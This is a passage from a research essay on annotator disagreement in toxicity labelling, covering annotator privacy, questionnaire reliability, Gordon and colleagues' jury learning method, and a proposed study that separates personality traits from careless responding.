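Small teams also make privacy harder to protect. Only one annotator labelled the Persian tweets, so anyone who found out who it was could match that person to any scores the dataset gave for them. Removing names isn't enough in larger datasets either. The MFQ-2 has six foundations with 25 possible scores each, which allows about 244 million combinations, so a person's full set of exact scores will often be unique. Orlikowski and colleagues found that even four demographic facts were sometimes enough for their model to distinguish individual annotators.

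Releasing scores only in broad bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high", lowers this risk but makes the data less precise. A project could instead keep the scores private and run other researchers' analyses for them. Neither measure removes the risk entirely, because someone could still guess at sensitive attitudes, such as views on race, from the labels themselves.

Long questionnaires are a further cost. Annotators in the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues spent about 18 minutes on the whole task, but only 7 of those on labelling. The other 11 went on instructions, demographic questions and 86 questionnaire statements. Shorter questionnaires save time but measure traits less reliably, and this weakens any correlation:

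observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 appears as about 0.21, and a study needs roughly twice as many annotators to detect it. A brief questionnaire can therefore create more work than it saves when each annotator labels only a few texts.

### Predicting each annotator and choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues keep every annotator's view and make the developer choose among them. Their method, jury learning, has four steps:

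1. Train a model to predict each annotator's label from the comment, the annotator's identity and the groups they belong to, much as a film service predicts one viewer's rating.
2. Have the developer specify a jury, for example six women and six men.
3. Draw annotators who fit the description, predict their labels for a new comment and average them.
4. Repeat the draw many times and use the median jury's verdict.

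They trained the model on the toxicity dataset by Deepak Kumar and colleagues, in which 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 comments from 0 to 4. Its predictions missed an individual's label by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier's average error was much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while jury learning's errors for the two groups were nearly equal (0.65 and 0.62). Jury learning also predicted the average verdict of real groups of ten annotators more accurately, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41.

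Most of the improvement came from information about individual annotators. A version given only annotators' groups had an error of 0.81. That small gain may also partly reflect information about individuals, because rare combinations of characteristics can identify a person. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations of demographic facts contribute substantially to predicting labels, whereas earlier work using single facts had found no contribution. Tests on annotators absent from the training data would show whether such combinations help by describing groups or by identifying individuals.

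Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose their own juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of jury therefore matters, though the changed verdicts aren't necessarily better.

The method needs the identity of each annotator, a fair number of labels from each (at least 20 in this dataset) and a record of any characteristic the developer wants to use. Small groups are a weak point because few annotators can represent them. The test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men, so a seat reserved for one would always go to one of those 54. The model also learns annotators' careless habits along with their sincere beliefs, and may give a vote to someone who clicked at random. The jurors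 never see the new comment, so a developer who claims their support is relying on a prediction of how they would label it.

Moderators could choose jurors by gender, race and politics, but not by moral values, which the dataset didn't record. With D3CODE, they could choose a jury with a particular range of care scores. That jury's labels would probably differ only slightly from a random jury's, because care scores explain so little of the variation in offensiveness labels.

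Later methods have made it easier to predict individual annotators' labels. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested, with the largest gains on AI safety labels, and trained about twice as fast. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on a research competition that included predicting each annotator's labels. One team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues, did this effectively by showing a language model examples of the annotator's previous labels (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025).

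A few of an annotator's past judgements can predict new ones better than a description of the person. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used what Reddit users had revealed about themselves to predict their verdicts on other people's behaviour. Demographic facts were the most useful type of disclosure, but five of the user's comments on similar situations worked better. In the study by Li and colleagues, past ratings also worked better than a summary of the person's values. Researchers who only want to predict their existing annotators' labels therefore have little need for a personality questionnaire. Traits would be more useful for predicting new annotators' labels, or for explaining why annotators differ.

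### A study to separate traits from carelessness

Explaining the differences requires a study that can distinguish personality from careless answers and response styles. The following design would mostly do so with 400 annotators in three sessions. That sample would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, somewhat smaller than the correlation of about 0.17 that appears to exist between care and severity in D3CODE.

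In the first session, annotators complete the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and MFQ-2. For each care statement, the researchers add one with the opposite meaning, such as "People in emotional pain should deal with it themselves". Anyone who agrees with both statements tends to agree regardless of what a statement says.

A week later, the annotators label 80 texts. The gap prevents one bad mood from affecting both the questionnaire and the labels, and because the questionnaire comes first, reading hostile comments can't influence the moral answers. Twenty texts are plainly harmless, 20 are plainly offensive and 40 are borderline. Half of the borderline texts have an identifiable victim, because agreeable people may judge those more severely and the rest more leniently. The researchers choose the plain cases in a pilot study, keeping only texts on which people with very different trait scores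 agree, so that the "right" answers don't reflect one group's standard.

There are four answers: "definitely not offensive", "probably not offensive", "probably offensive" and "definitely offensive". With two options on each side, someone who clicks at random marks about half of the texts as offensive. The pilot should also ensure that careful annotators mark about half of the borderline texts as offensive on average, so that random clicking doesn't make anyone look lenient or severe. Random clicking could then weaken a real correlation with a trait, but it couldn't easily create a false one. Half of the annotators see the options in reverse order, in case some people always choose the first.

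A month later, everyone labels the same 80 texts again. Five invented annotators show what the results could distinguish:

| Annotator | Harmless texts marked offensive (of 20) | Plainly offensive texts marked (of 20) | Borderline texts marked (of 40) | Borderline texts put on the same side again (of 40) | "Definitely" answers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, average | 0 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 44 |
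| Careful, lenient | 0 | 19 | 12 | 33 | 44 |
| Careful, severe | 1 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 44 |
| Attentive half the time | 5 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 42 |
| Prefers strong options | 0 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 76 |

The lenient and severe annotators differ on borderline texts but make few mistakes on clear ones. The inattentive annotator makes mistakes in both directions and is less likely to give a text the same label twice. The annotator who prefers strong options chooses "definitely" nearly every time, without favouring "offensive" or "not offensive".

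The researchers can then estimate:

severity on borderline texts = average + (a × agreeableness) + (b × care) + (c × mistakes on plain texts) + (d × habit of agreeing) + (e × "definitely" answers) + remainder

If a or b stays clearly different from zero in both labelling sessions, carelessness and response style are poor explanations for it. Fitting the model separately to texts with and without a victim would test the two opposite predictions about agreeableness. Conscientiousness needs more caution, because it probably reduces mistakes, and controlling for mistakes would then remove part of its effect.

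The study would take each person about an hour. At the Berkeley project's rate of about $8.57 an hour, paying 400 people would cost around $3,400 before platform fees. The researchers would need to recruit extra people because some will not return for later sessions. Those who drop out may be the least conscientious, so the final sample could understate how much carelessness affects ordinary annotation. To protect privacy, the researchers could link each person's sessions with a random code and destroy the list matching codes to people after the last session.

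Even a clear result would leave the cause uncertain, because something else, such as a religious upbringing, could affect both traits and labels. The researchers should also ask annotators about religion and free speech, and report the results with and without controlling for the answers.
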